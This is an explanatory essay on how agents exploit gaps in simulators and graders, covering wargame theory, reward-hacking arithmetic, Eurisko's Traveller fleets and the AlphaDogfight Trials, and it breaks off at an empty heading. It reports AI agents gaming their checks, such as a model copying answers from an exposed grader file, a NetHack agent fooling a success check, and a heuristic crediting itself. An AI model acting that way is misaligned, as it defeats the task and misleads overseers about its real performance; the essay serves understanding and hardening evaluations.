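# When AI agents exploit the rules of the simulator that evaluates them

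## How gaps in a simulator shape what an agent learns

A simulator is a model that stands in for something too dangerous, expensive or slow to try for real. Armed forces use simulators to rehearse wars, and AI developers use them to train and test software agents. Every simulator leaves something out, and an agent trying to score highly in one, whether a person or a neural network, learns to act in a world with those gaps. The agent may then settle on a strategy that wins in the simulator but makes little sense outside it. In a 2020 contest between simulated fighter jets, for example, AI pilots favoured head-on gun attacks.

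### Wargames, training runs and evaluations

A wargame is a model of conflict, without real forces, in which the players' decisions affect the course of events. The definition goes back to Peter Perla, a wargame designer whose 1990 book *The Art of Wargaming* supplied the framework for *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), by Weuve, Perla and colleagues. *Wargame Pathologies* examines military games element by element to find out why they fail, a method called Game Element Analysis. By convention, the friendly side is Blue and the opposing side is Red. A control cell, or White cell, runs the game. Its members enforce the rules, stop physically impossible moves, decide what each move leads to (adjudication) and tell the players the result.

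*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) distinguishes two ways of adjudicating a war game. In rigidly assessed games, rules and combat tables settle every movement, detection and hit, and the result is whatever those rules produce. In freely assessed games, umpires use their judgement, and the sponsor's wishes and the time available also influence the result. Both kinds follow the basic cycle described in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016). A player studies a situation and chooses a course of action, and the game's method of evaluation determines how likely that action is to succeed.

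Reinforcement learning runs a similar cycle without people. An agent acts, a program computes what happens next and returns a number, the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. No person watches the robot, so whatever the program computes counts as what happened.

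An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system takes many actions in an environment and receives a score for the result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a fairly typical one. (Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.) A language model receives written instructions and fifteen minutes to carry them out on an isolated computer with a command line and a Python interpreter. Software logs every command and every file the model reads or writes. The full record of the run is called the transcript. A grader, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether the result counts as a success, then recomputes the correct answer out of the agent's reach and marks the work pass or fail. The grader acts as the umpire. Grading with fixed tests resembles a rigid game, while grading by a language model's judgement resembles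 a free one.

Perla also supplied a standard for judging such exercises. In the definition that Weuve and colleagues quote, a wargame is valid to the degree that its "process and results represent real problems" and not artificial ones that exist only because of the game. The process matters for AI agents because an agent can submit the right answer after copying it from a file that the evaluators left accessible. The result looks like the solution to a real problem, even though the agent solved only the artificial problem of finding the file.

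### Three kinds of artifact

Rubel used the term "game artifacts" for simulation defects that corrupt the links between cause and effect in a game. If an umpire uses the wrong weapons table to determine the outcome of an engagement, the mistake affects every later decision based on that outcome. In a slightly broader sense that also covers software agents, an artifact is any feature of play or behaviour that comes from how the simulator is built rather than from what it represents. An exploit is a strategy that scores well because of an artifact and would score worse without it. Three kinds of artifact account for most exploits.

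A missing model is an effect that the simulator does not compute. For example, a convoy simulator might compute speed and fuel but not engine wear. The top-scoring plan could then be to drive the trucks at full speed for six days, because they never break down.

Lenient adjudication means that an umpire or grader accepts a result they should reject. Wargamers call it a hand wave when, for example, a hurried umpire lets a player move a brigade across a river overnight without asking whether the brigade has bridging equipment.

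An absent consequence is a harm that would occur after the game ends or outside it. If a game stops after turn ten, a player can fire every remaining missile on that turn, because they won't be needed on turn eleven. Rubel often saw players take more risks than they would in a real war, because no lives were at stake, there might be no subordinate commanders to protest, and there was no "tomorrow" after the last move. Blue players in Cold War games commonly lost groups of amphibious ships that they had left in exposed positions.

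These kinds overlap, and some artifacts fit none of them well. Weuve and colleagues mention a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computerised training game, with the radars off. The game changed from two-minute to thirty-second turns when missiles were on their way, so the officer waited for the change, switched on the radars and fired at the incoming strike. The change in turn length gave the officer information that no real ship would have. Dharna and colleagues contrast human players, who may respect unwritten constraints out of common sense, with an AI agent, which is "bound only by what is actually implemented". The officer's tactic qualifies this contrast, since human restraint probably depends a good deal on how much the player wants to win.

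### Why the worst strategy can have the highest score

The mechanism behind all of this fits in one line. Let *V* be the real value of a strategy, meaning how well it would do in the situation that the simulator represents, and let *E* be the simulator's error about that strategy. The score *S* is the sum:

*S* = *V* + *E*

An agent that searches for the highest *S* is searching for both high *V* and high *E*, and the score doesn't separate them.

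| Strategy | Real value *V* | Error *E* | Score *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The agent picks C, which is by far the worst of the three. C beats A because its advantage in error (0.80) exceeds its disadvantage in value (0.50). For A to rank first again, the designers need to bring C's error below 0.50, but they don't need a perfect simulator.

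The overall size of the errors is therefore a poor guide to the danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the point that a constant error changes no ranking, so the danger depends on which behaviour the error favours. For example, adding 0.30 to every score in the table would leave the ranking unchanged.

Spot checks can miss the problem too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible outputs from a language model. Two of them make up 98 per cent of the model's ordinary output, and the better of the two earns the higher reward. The third, which appears 2 per cent of the time, has the lowest true quality (0.4, against 0.9 and 0.6) but earns the highest reward. Anyone who tested the reward on a handful of typical outputs would conclude that it worked.

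Searching longer makes the problem worse because it turns up rarer strategies, and exploits are often rare. Suppose an agent tries strategies at random and keeps the one that has scored highest. Each try has a 1 per cent chance of finding C, a 49.5 per cent chance of finding A and a 49.5 per cent chance of finding B.

| Tries | Chance of having found C | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
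| 1 | 1% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The score rises with each row of the table. Real value rises a little at first, because a few extra tries help the agent find A and not just B, and then it collapses. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. They studied systems that generate several answers and return the one with the best score, and they liken the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's worth. They show that true quality can also improve throughout, decline throughout, or decline and then recover, depending on how the score relates to quality. Extreme errors matter most. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as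 very large errors become more common relative to the spread of real value, strong optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

A wargame is usually played only once, so its players are near the top of the table, but a reinforcement-learning agent can play millions of rounds. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. It achieved an unprecedented 40 per cent success rate without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, during which every monster keeps changing its appearance, and waited until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success could not distinguish this monster from the real Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply.

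*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) deliberately planted flaws in text games. Language models often needed several games to discover a flaw, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same base architecture and initial training. The one whose later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning exploited its tasks in 13.9 per cent of runs, the other in 0.6 per cent. Because the two models differ in all of their later training, the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

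Greater capability can also reduce exploitation, however. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) estimated the error term directly for coding agents. The agents could see tests of single features but not tests that combined those features, and the estimate was the difference between the two pass rates. Additional search did not remove the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse. Yet stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones. This may be partly because some of the gap probably comes from bad programming rather than exploitation. A better agent also has more good strategies within reach, and so less need for C.

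### Adding the missing piece

A strange winning strategy may also be a discovery. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program by the company DeepMind, played a kind of move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The program won the game, and the move, now known as Move 37, changed how people think about Go. AlphaGo cannot have been exploiting a gap between the simulator and the real game, because the rules of Go are the whole game and *E* is therefore zero for every strategy. Simulators of war and software development can differ from the real thing, so we can't tell from surprise alone whether a strategy is a discovery or an exploit.

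Adding the missing feature to the simulator and rerunning the strategy can show whether its success depended on the gap. In the convoy simulator, this means adding engine wear and repeating the six-day dash. If the plan still beats the alternatives, the missing wear was not the reason for its success. If it falls behind them, the plan was an exploit.

In an example from Thaman, OpenAI's o3 model had to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight steps. It found a grader file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. When the same model couldn't access that file, it did the task as intended. Closing such shortcuts across the benchmark cut exploits by 87.7 per cent without lowering the success rate. The agents could mostly do the tasks without exploits, but the original set-up had made this hard to see.

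Re-running the old strategy isn't enough to test a repair, since an agent can look for another way to the same advantage. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found that a patch could block a recorded exploit but leave the protected information reachable by another route. So they replay the exploit with nothing changed except the repair, then have agents attempt the task afresh, and audit any new passes by the original standard. They also check that honest solutions still earn full credit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) similarly requires that known good solutions still pass after a repair and that a fresh solver can still find one, so that a repair that makes the task impossible isn't mistaken for a complete success.

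A patch also has to fix the mechanism that makes a loophole work. In the simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), many patches targeted the visible form of a loophole, and the models kept exploiting it in ways that complied with the patch's wording.

The harder limitation is that someone has to suspect a factor is missing before they can add it. A strategy that still works after engine wear is added may depend on the absence of mud. Adding everything would not solve this, because each addition is a model with its own errors. Rubel also argued that excessive detail obscures the relationships a game is meant to show, and does at least as much damage as leaving out something significant.

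### Flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the objective from flaws in the environment. When the objective is flawed, the agent stays within the intended mechanics, but the score rewards the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, knocking over targets that kept reappearing, and outscored human players by about 20 per cent without finishing the race. When the environment is flawed, the score may be sensible, but the agent earns it through a glitch or an omission. One agent learned the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it, and found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rounds, which would not have worked in the real game.

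Designers repair the objective by changing what earns reward, and the environment by fixing bugs or enforcing a constraint they had left unstated. Missing models are usually flaws in the environment, while absent consequences are more often flaws in the objective, because scoring ends before the consequences would occur. Wargames can also leave out consequences. Weuve and colleagues describe players who win by starting a global war, in games whose designers thought it too obvious to mention that this was not a victory.

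Lenient adjudication is hard to classify as a flaw in the environment or in the objective, because a grader is part of the agent's surroundings and also assigns its score. Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary is fuzzy and classify some of their cases by the fix. If an agent wins by running off the edge of the playing area, they place the flaw in the environment when researchers fix it by building a wall, and in the objective when researchers deduct points for leaving.

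## Eurisko's fleets in the Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982

An early, well-documented case of a program exploiting a wargame comes from Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Entrants designed fleets of warships on paper, then fought each other with dice and combat tables. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won at the Origins games convention in 1981 and 1982 with fleets he had developed using his program Eurisko. Before the first tournament he had never played the game or seen anyone play it. Lenat wrote that the first win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's reconstruction, lists three separate national tournaments in 1981 and no play-off between their winners.

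### What a trillion credits could buy

A fleet could cost up to a trillion credits and contain up to 100 ships. Armour protected a ship but made it more expensive, heavier and less agile, and therefore easier to hit. A bigger engine could restore the agility but needed more fuel. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Lenat, counts about 50 such choices per ship, with roughly ten options for each, so a single ship had about 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

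In battle, each player put some ships in a front line and kept the rest in reserve. The enemy could reach the reserve only once the line had no working weapons. Both sides fired at the same time, and dice and tables determined hits and damage. Players could choose targets, swap ships between line and reserve and sometimes set the range, but little else. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, the player Derek Wildstar considered this lack of manoeuvre a major weakness. It meant that the designs of the two fleets decided most battles before they began. The game was rigidly assessed, in Rubel's sense, and no umpire could reject a legal fleet for being absurd.

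The game's designers had searched for the best fleet using linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of quantities under fixed constraints. They concluded that it consisted of about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one as its starting point.

### How Eurisko searched

Lenat typed in 146 concepts, ranging from "armor" and "meson gun" to "game". The entry for energy guns has a creation date of 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. Each concept had a worth from 0 to 1,000, which the program revised as results came in.

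Eurisko then repeatedly altered a fleet, threw out illegal variants and simulated a battle, which took between two and thirty minutes. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several candidate heuristics (rules of thumb) that would each have favoured the winning design. It checked them against records of earlier battles. If several survived, it built new fleets that each followed one heuristic and broke the others, and made those fleets fight. The surviving heuristics guided the next alterations. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the heuristics involved but lowered their worth, and tried a very different design.

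The alterations were random at first, but patterns soon emerged. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100, because a ship could carry enough plating to be immune to them. The most general heuristic was to choose a nearly extreme value for almost everything. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. This is plausible, since the 1,300 hours of computing that Lenat reports would allow about eight minutes per battle.

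Each morning Lenat read through Eurisko's results from the night, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. In a companion paper from the same year, he added that Eurisko found one of its most powerful tactics more or less by accident and did not recognise its importance.

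Lenat never released the code, and some players doubt even the 40 per cent. One contributor to *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion on a Traveller forum, thinks he more likely had help from a keen games club. After Lenat died in 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding the program and files related to Traveller in a Stanford archive. Another enthusiast has since run the program with almost no changes. According to *Eurisko lives*, a post on the same forum, the people working on it have promised to release the Traveller material, which may show how much the program contributed. The doubts matter less for the exploits themselves, because a Traveller magazine published the 1981 fleet and anyone can compare it with the rules.

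Eurisko also exploited Lenat's scoring system. One of the first heuristics it created quickly reached a worth of nearly 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found it hard to stop because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small core of code where they could not modify it.

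### The armoured fleet of 1981

According to Lenat, the mainstay of Eurisko's 1981 fleet was slow and heavily armoured, while most ships in its 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. His companion paper also describes the 1981 ships as having nearly minimal agility and maximal armour. Retellings disagree about whether Eurisko's ships had light or heavy armour, probably because they run the two years together, which *Note to Self* describes as common in casual conversation.

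The ship list in Munn and colleagues adds up to 96 vessels, of which 75 were identical missile ships of 11,100 tons. Their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap. Most opponents had about 20 ships, each with a single huge gun, many secondary energy weapons, light armour and fairly high agility. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
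|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko's fleet defeated the opponent in the fifth exchange. It lost more ships than the opponent in every exchange, but it had more ships to begin with. In the first exchange, Eurisko lost 16 per cent of its ships and the opponent lost 25 per cent. The opponent's huge guns could destroy a ship with one shot, but most of them sank only one ship per exchange, however cheap that ship was. Each big ship the opponent lost also left it with one fewer gun for the next exchange.

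Eurisko's ships also carried equipment that was useless in combat. Most had a single laser among some 50 weapon batteries, just to absorb damage. Hans Rancke-Madsen, another player on the mailing list, explained that this probably worked because the defender chose which system of a given type to lose when a hit knocked out a weapon, so a player could sacrifice the useless weapons and keep the missiles.

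A few specialist ships covered unusual situations. In one simulation, a tiny, agile lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet because the enemy kept failing to hit it. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of its fleets. It then developed a ship with a weak hull and one easily aimed weapon solely to destroy enemy lifeboats.

The lifeboat, a ship that could not be hit, won the final without firing. Lenat's last opponent had a heavily armoured fleet similar to his own. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could withdraw every ship except the lifeboat for repair and effectively restart the battle, repeating this until he was winning. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. By Lenat's account, only his first opponent fought to the end, and the others resigned within two exchanges or before the first shot. The tournament therefore tested the fleet less thoroughly than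 six straight wins might suggest.

### Losses that vanished between rounds

After each round, the organisers restored the winner's fleet to its original state. Losing 50 of its 96 ships therefore did not weaken Eurisko in the next round, provided that it won. This is a clear example of an absent consequence, because in a war those ships would be missing from the next battle. Players were not penalised for dead crew either. At 131 crew per ship, the figure in the published list, the 50 ships would have carried about 6,500 people.

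Crews mattered only through the damage model, the rules for how much harm a hit did. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first such hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before. None of the crew sizes in the 1981 list matches this design, so it may have belonged to the 1982 fleet or been used only in the simulator.

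Traveller players have long argued that a campaign would have favoured a different fleet. Their best evidence is how Eurisko's fleet carried its fuel. Each of the 75 main ships held 555 tons internally and another 5,550 tons in drop tanks, which it could jettison before fighting. Kenneth Hagler noted on the mailing list that no ship in the fleet could jump to another star system without such tanks. In *What is a Safari Ship?*, another forum discussion, a player imagines a tournament in which the survivors of each battle must jump to the next one under their own power. Eurisko's fleet would win the first round but forfeit the second unless it received new tanks.

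The effect of lost ships is less certain, though Lenat's figures allow a rough calculation. In the first exchange, each big ship sank about 0.75 of Eurisko's ships, while each of Eurisko's sank about 0.05 of a big one. These rates also fit the second exchange, but they understate the later losses on both sides. If the 46 survivors had gone straight on to face 20 fresh big ships, then at those rates they would all have been sunk within four exchanges and would have sunk only about five big ships. But the other winners would have lost ships too. The 46 could still have beaten an opponent with 12 big ships left, though not one with 13. The outcome therefore depends on how badly conventional fleets damaged each other, which Lenat does not report.

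Nobody has added the missing attrition and rerun the tournament. Hagler and Rancke-Madsen suspected that Eurisko's fleet would lose to a fleet from a long-running campaign they knew of, but that campaign's referee had changed many other rules too. The players who debate this in *What is a Safari Ship?* agree, however, that Eurisko would have produced a very different fleet under campaign rules.

One of them also defends the program, arguing that the fleet was legal, so the rules were at fault, and Eurisko helped the designers by exposing the flaws. This seems right about the game, since the designers' own analysis and nearly all the human entrants had missed the winning strategy. Lenat wasn't cheating either, since his stated goal was to win the tournament and not to "break new ground in real warfare". But the defence doesn't make the fleet a good guide to which warships a navy should buy.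 Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and perhaps little that applied to real naval design.

Some of the result may still have been sound. Beating a few expensive ships with many cheap ones did not depend on free repairs between rounds, and the runner-up had arrived at a similar, less extreme fleet. The case for heavy armour looks weaker, because a real insight into naval warfare should survive a change in tournament rules, and Eurisko abandoned armour when the rules changed the following year. However, the organisers also seem to have raised the technology available to players each year, so the two tournaments are not strictly comparable.

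### Rule changes and the fleet of 1982

The organisers responded by closing the loopholes they had seen.

| Tactic | Advantage | Rule change |
|---|---|---|
| An unhittable ship holds the line while the others repair | A losing player can restart the battle | Ban on repairs, 1982 |
| Fighters carry their own transport gear and jettison it on arrival | The fleet needs no carriers | Ban on the design, 1982 |
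| Warships serve as the compulsory fuel tenders and swap places with damaged ships | Tonnage meant for the rear can fight | Slower swaps, 1982 |
| Ships carry fuel in drop tanks | They are faster, though the battle may leave them stranded | Ban on drop tanks, 1983 |

The organisers also announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before play. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time in the first year. The new rules made many of Eurisko's designs illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still held. One of these, a preference for nearly extreme values, quickly led to a ship with massive weapons and practically no defence. Its presence in the fleet made the opponent in the 1982 final resign without firing a shot. Most of the fleet's ships were fast and unarmoured, and they still had no large guns even though the new rules had made such guns much cheaper.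 Experienced players jeered at the fleet as they had in 1981.

According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. For example, a damaged ship could reduce the agility of the whole fleet, so Eurisko designed a ship that fired on itself and sank if it was damaged. The rules penalized a fleet for keeping a crippled ship but not for destroying it and its crew. Lenat does not say whether any ship had to do this at the tournament.

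The rule changes stopped the tactics they were aimed at. The unhittable ship, for instance, was of little use once nothing could be repaired behind it. But each change dealt with only one tactic, and Lenat mentions no change to the restoration of fleets between rounds. The ban on drop tanks made it harder to win with a fleet that couldn't leave the battlefield, but a winner with 46 ships left would still start the next round with 96, which was the other half of the players' complaint. The changes also made things harder for other entrants, who had to design for new rules at short notice.

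Eurisko never competed under the 1983 rules. In the paper he revised in October 1982, Lenat was still looking forward to the next tournament. He later told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and that he withdrew.

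## Head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16 fighter jets. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran them in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range. Heron Systems won with an agent that flew straight at its opponents, shot at them from the front and turned away at the last moment. American military pilots are not allowed to do this in training. As in the Traveller tournaments, a winner that barely survived scored as much as one that escaped unharmed.

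### The contest and its simulator

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) hosted the contest and built the simulator. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory based it on JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft responds to its controls. JSBSim has a good reputation for its flight physics, but the simulator's gun model was far cruder, and the winning tactic depended on that gun model.

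Eight teams took part, ranging from a university research institute to the defence company Lockheed Martin. In trials in November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents that APL had written. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the most advanced had learned by playing against itself. At the first trial, the teams' agents could barely fly. By the finals, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron's agent had trained for about five weeks, fighting billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents.

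The finals took place on 18–20 August 2020. The agents spent a day fighting APL's opponents and a day fighting each other, and the best four went on to a knockout. Each knockout match had 20 fights in which neither side started with an advantage.

| Match | Kills |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems v Aurora | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
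| Heron Systems v human pilot (five fights) | 5–0 |

The human was an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger and more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger flew the simulated F-16 with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. Each fight began at the merge, when two fighters pass each other head-on. Heron's agent won the first four fights quickly. Banger then said that a fighter pilot's standard moves weren't working, tried sharper evasive manoeuvres in the fifth fight and lasted longer, but still lost. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* reports that the agent made 15 valid uses of its gun and Banger made none.

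Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the instructor course, so the result did not depend on one company's software.

### A gun without bullets

The team behind Lockheed Martin's agent published the scoring rule. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone projecting from the aircraft's nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

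*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

The rate was therefore 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet, 1 at 500 feet and 0 at any closer range. The cone was 2 degrees wide, or 1 degree on each side of the nose. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, spoke of a 1-degree cone, probably meaning the angle on each side. The cone allowed an aiming error of about 52 feet at 3,000 feet and about 9 feet at 500 feet.

An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it descended below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The simulator ran at 50 steps per second and gave each agent the position, velocity, orientation and health of both aircraft, with no sensor noise.

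The simulator left out several features of a real gun attack. The agents did not have to pull a trigger, because damage began as soon as the opponent entered the cone. Bullets effectively arrived instantly and never ran out. Pope and colleagues list only three ways for a fight to end, which are an aircraft losing all its health, an aircraft dropping below the altitude floor, and time running out, so two aircraft could apparently collide and keep fighting. Debris could not harm the winner, because the fight stopped when the loser's health reached zero.

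Some of these missing models helped head-on attacks more than others. Unlimited ammunition probably mattered little, since a second or two on target was enough to win. Instant bullets helped less in head-on attacks than against a target crossing the attacker's path, which a real pilot has to aim ahead of. The lack of collisions mattered much more, because a head-on attack puts the two aircraft on a collision course. The formula also left out the direction of the attack, so a shot from the front was as effective as one from behind at the same range. The navy commander, however, considered a real gunshot from the front unlikely to hit.

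### What a head-on pass was worth

Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other at 800 feet per second each, so the gap closes at 1,600 feet per second. One of them keeps its nose exactly on the other. The target is in range while the gap shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500:

time in range = 2500 / 1600 = 1.56 seconds

The damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over that time, so it averages 0.5:

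damage = 1.56 × 0.5 = 0.78

If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, the target has 0.22 left.

A steady chase from behind does damage faster.

| | Head-on pass | Tail chase at 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per second | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0.8 throughout |
| Time needed for 0.78 damage | 1.56 seconds | 0.98 seconds |
| Can the target shoot back? | Yes | No |

Getting into position for a tail chase is difficult because the opponent is trying to do the same. A head-on shot is available as soon as the two aircraft turn back towards each other after the merge.

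Pope and colleagues do not give the starting health. If it was 1, a single perfect pass would be fatal only if the aircraft closed at 1,250 feet per second or less. They report that their agent usually died in the first exchange with Heron's agent, so the aircraft were probably flying more slowly than in this example, or started with health below 1.

Both aircraft can shoot during a head-on pass, so the one that holds its aim better wins. Suppose one agent is on target throughout each pass and the other for 60 per cent of it, spread evenly. The first agent destroys the second during their second pass and survives with a health of 0.40. A real aircraft that had taken more than half the fire needed to destroy it might well be crippled. But Pope and colleagues describe no loss of performance as health falls, and the winner's damage did not carry over to the next fight.

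Bell gave much the same explanation for Heron's victory over Lockheed Martin. The two agents would point at each other and both do damage, but Lockheed's drifted out of line for fractions of a second, when only Heron's was scoring. He credited the smooth control of Heron's agent, which made adjustments about 10 times a second, while most competitors' agents seemed to make about 50. In a live question-and-answer session quoted by Aviation Today (2020), Bell explained that an agent with fewer chances to correct its course had to ensure that its next three seconds of flight would keep the opponent in the cone.

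Range mattered too. In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. It tended to break off inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept closing in. In the example above, the stretch from 800 feet to 500 lasts only 0.19 seconds but accounts for 0.18 of the 0.78 damage, or nearly a quarter. Heron's agent usually had little health left when it won, so this last stretch could easily have decided fights.

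The margins were so fine that rounding errors could change the winner. Lockheed's team found that the same neural network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but they built up over a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team responded by cutting off the extra decimal places.

### How rewards taught agents to chase or charge

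The simulator rewarded only damage. An untrained agent almost never inflicts any, so it has little to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added rewards for behaviour that should lead to damage, a technique called reward shaping. They trained three policies (learned rules for choosing actions) and a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second.

The control-zone policy learned to get behind the opponent, as human pilots do. One of its rewards depended on whether the agent was pointing at the opponent and whether it was behind the opponent's tail. The aggressive and conservative shooter policies had a simpler term instead, which considered only where the agent was pointing. For an agent with perfect aim, the terms work out as follows:

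| Position of the agent | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | +1 | 0 |
| Head-on to the opponent | −1 | 0 |

The shooters' term has a maximum of zero. The control-zone policy thus lost two points by attacking from the front instead of from behind, while the shooters lost nothing. All three policies also received a bonus for having the opponent in their sights and a penalty for being in the opponent's. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The aggressive shooter's bonus was up to twice as large at close range, so it moved in close for the most damaging shots.

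DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. In Lockheed's case, a change to the training simulator may have done more harm. Fights at normal health ended so soon after the first hit that the shooter policies had few examples of shooting to learn from, so the engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health during training. The engineers suspect that this is why their agent prioritised its position for the next pass over immediate damage. That would often be sensible in a fight ten times as long, but in the final there was usually no next pass. The engineers had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent get away.

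Lockheed's agent probably flew more realistically in some respects, since it had learned from expert advice to get behind an opponent. This helped only when it survived the first exchange, after which it could generally gain and keep the advantage. The contest's scoring did not reward caution during that exchange. A team that builds realism into its agent's reward can therefore put the agent at a disadvantage if the contest's simulator lacks the same realism.

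### The altitude floor and the 500-foot bubble

The simulator enforced one of the safety limits that pilots train under but not another. An aircraft lost the fight if it dropped below an altitude floor of 1,000 feet, which stood in for the ground. The navy trains with a floor of 5,000 feet to leave a safety margin. Bell said that in earlier trials Heron's agents had broken the floor almost half the time when defending, so the team made fixing this its priority. In the fifth fight against Banger, the pilot descended towards the floor to exploit the old weakness, but the agent stayed above it.

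Lockheed's engineers added a penalty for flying low that started at about 1,400 feet and reached its maximum near the floor. The version they entered in the finals had not lost any of 300 evaluation fights by flying too low. However, according to the Center for Public Integrity, one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

In training, pilots must also stay at least 500 feet apart and may not shoot from near head-on. The simulator did not include these rules, and Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme at DARPA, said that the aircraft routinely broke both. Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Shots did no damage within 500 feet, so agents had no reason to fly closer, but the scoring did not penalise them for it.

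By a rough calculation, the missing 500-foot separation rule would have forced both aircraft to stop aiming while they were still 2,100 feet apart. This assumes the same head-on pass at 1,600 feet per second, with both aircraft breaking away in opposite directions at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. Each has to move 250 feet sideways, which takes 1.3 seconds, and in that time the gap closes by 2,100 feet.

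| Required separation | Distance at which aiming stops | Damage with perfect aim |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 2,100 feet | 0.10 |
| 100 feet | 940 feet | 0.53 |
| None | 500 feet | 0.78 |

With the training rule in force, a head-on pass would have been worth about an eighth as much. Even that is an overestimate, because no aircraft reaches 9 g instantly. If only one aircraft turned, it would have to start turning at a range of almost 3,000 feet and would do practically no damage.

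The 500-foot rule exists mainly to stop pilots from killing each other in training, and it would not apply in a real fight. But distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys another aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. In war, a pilot would probably accept less than 500 feet but still want more than the simulator required.

### Artifact or skill?

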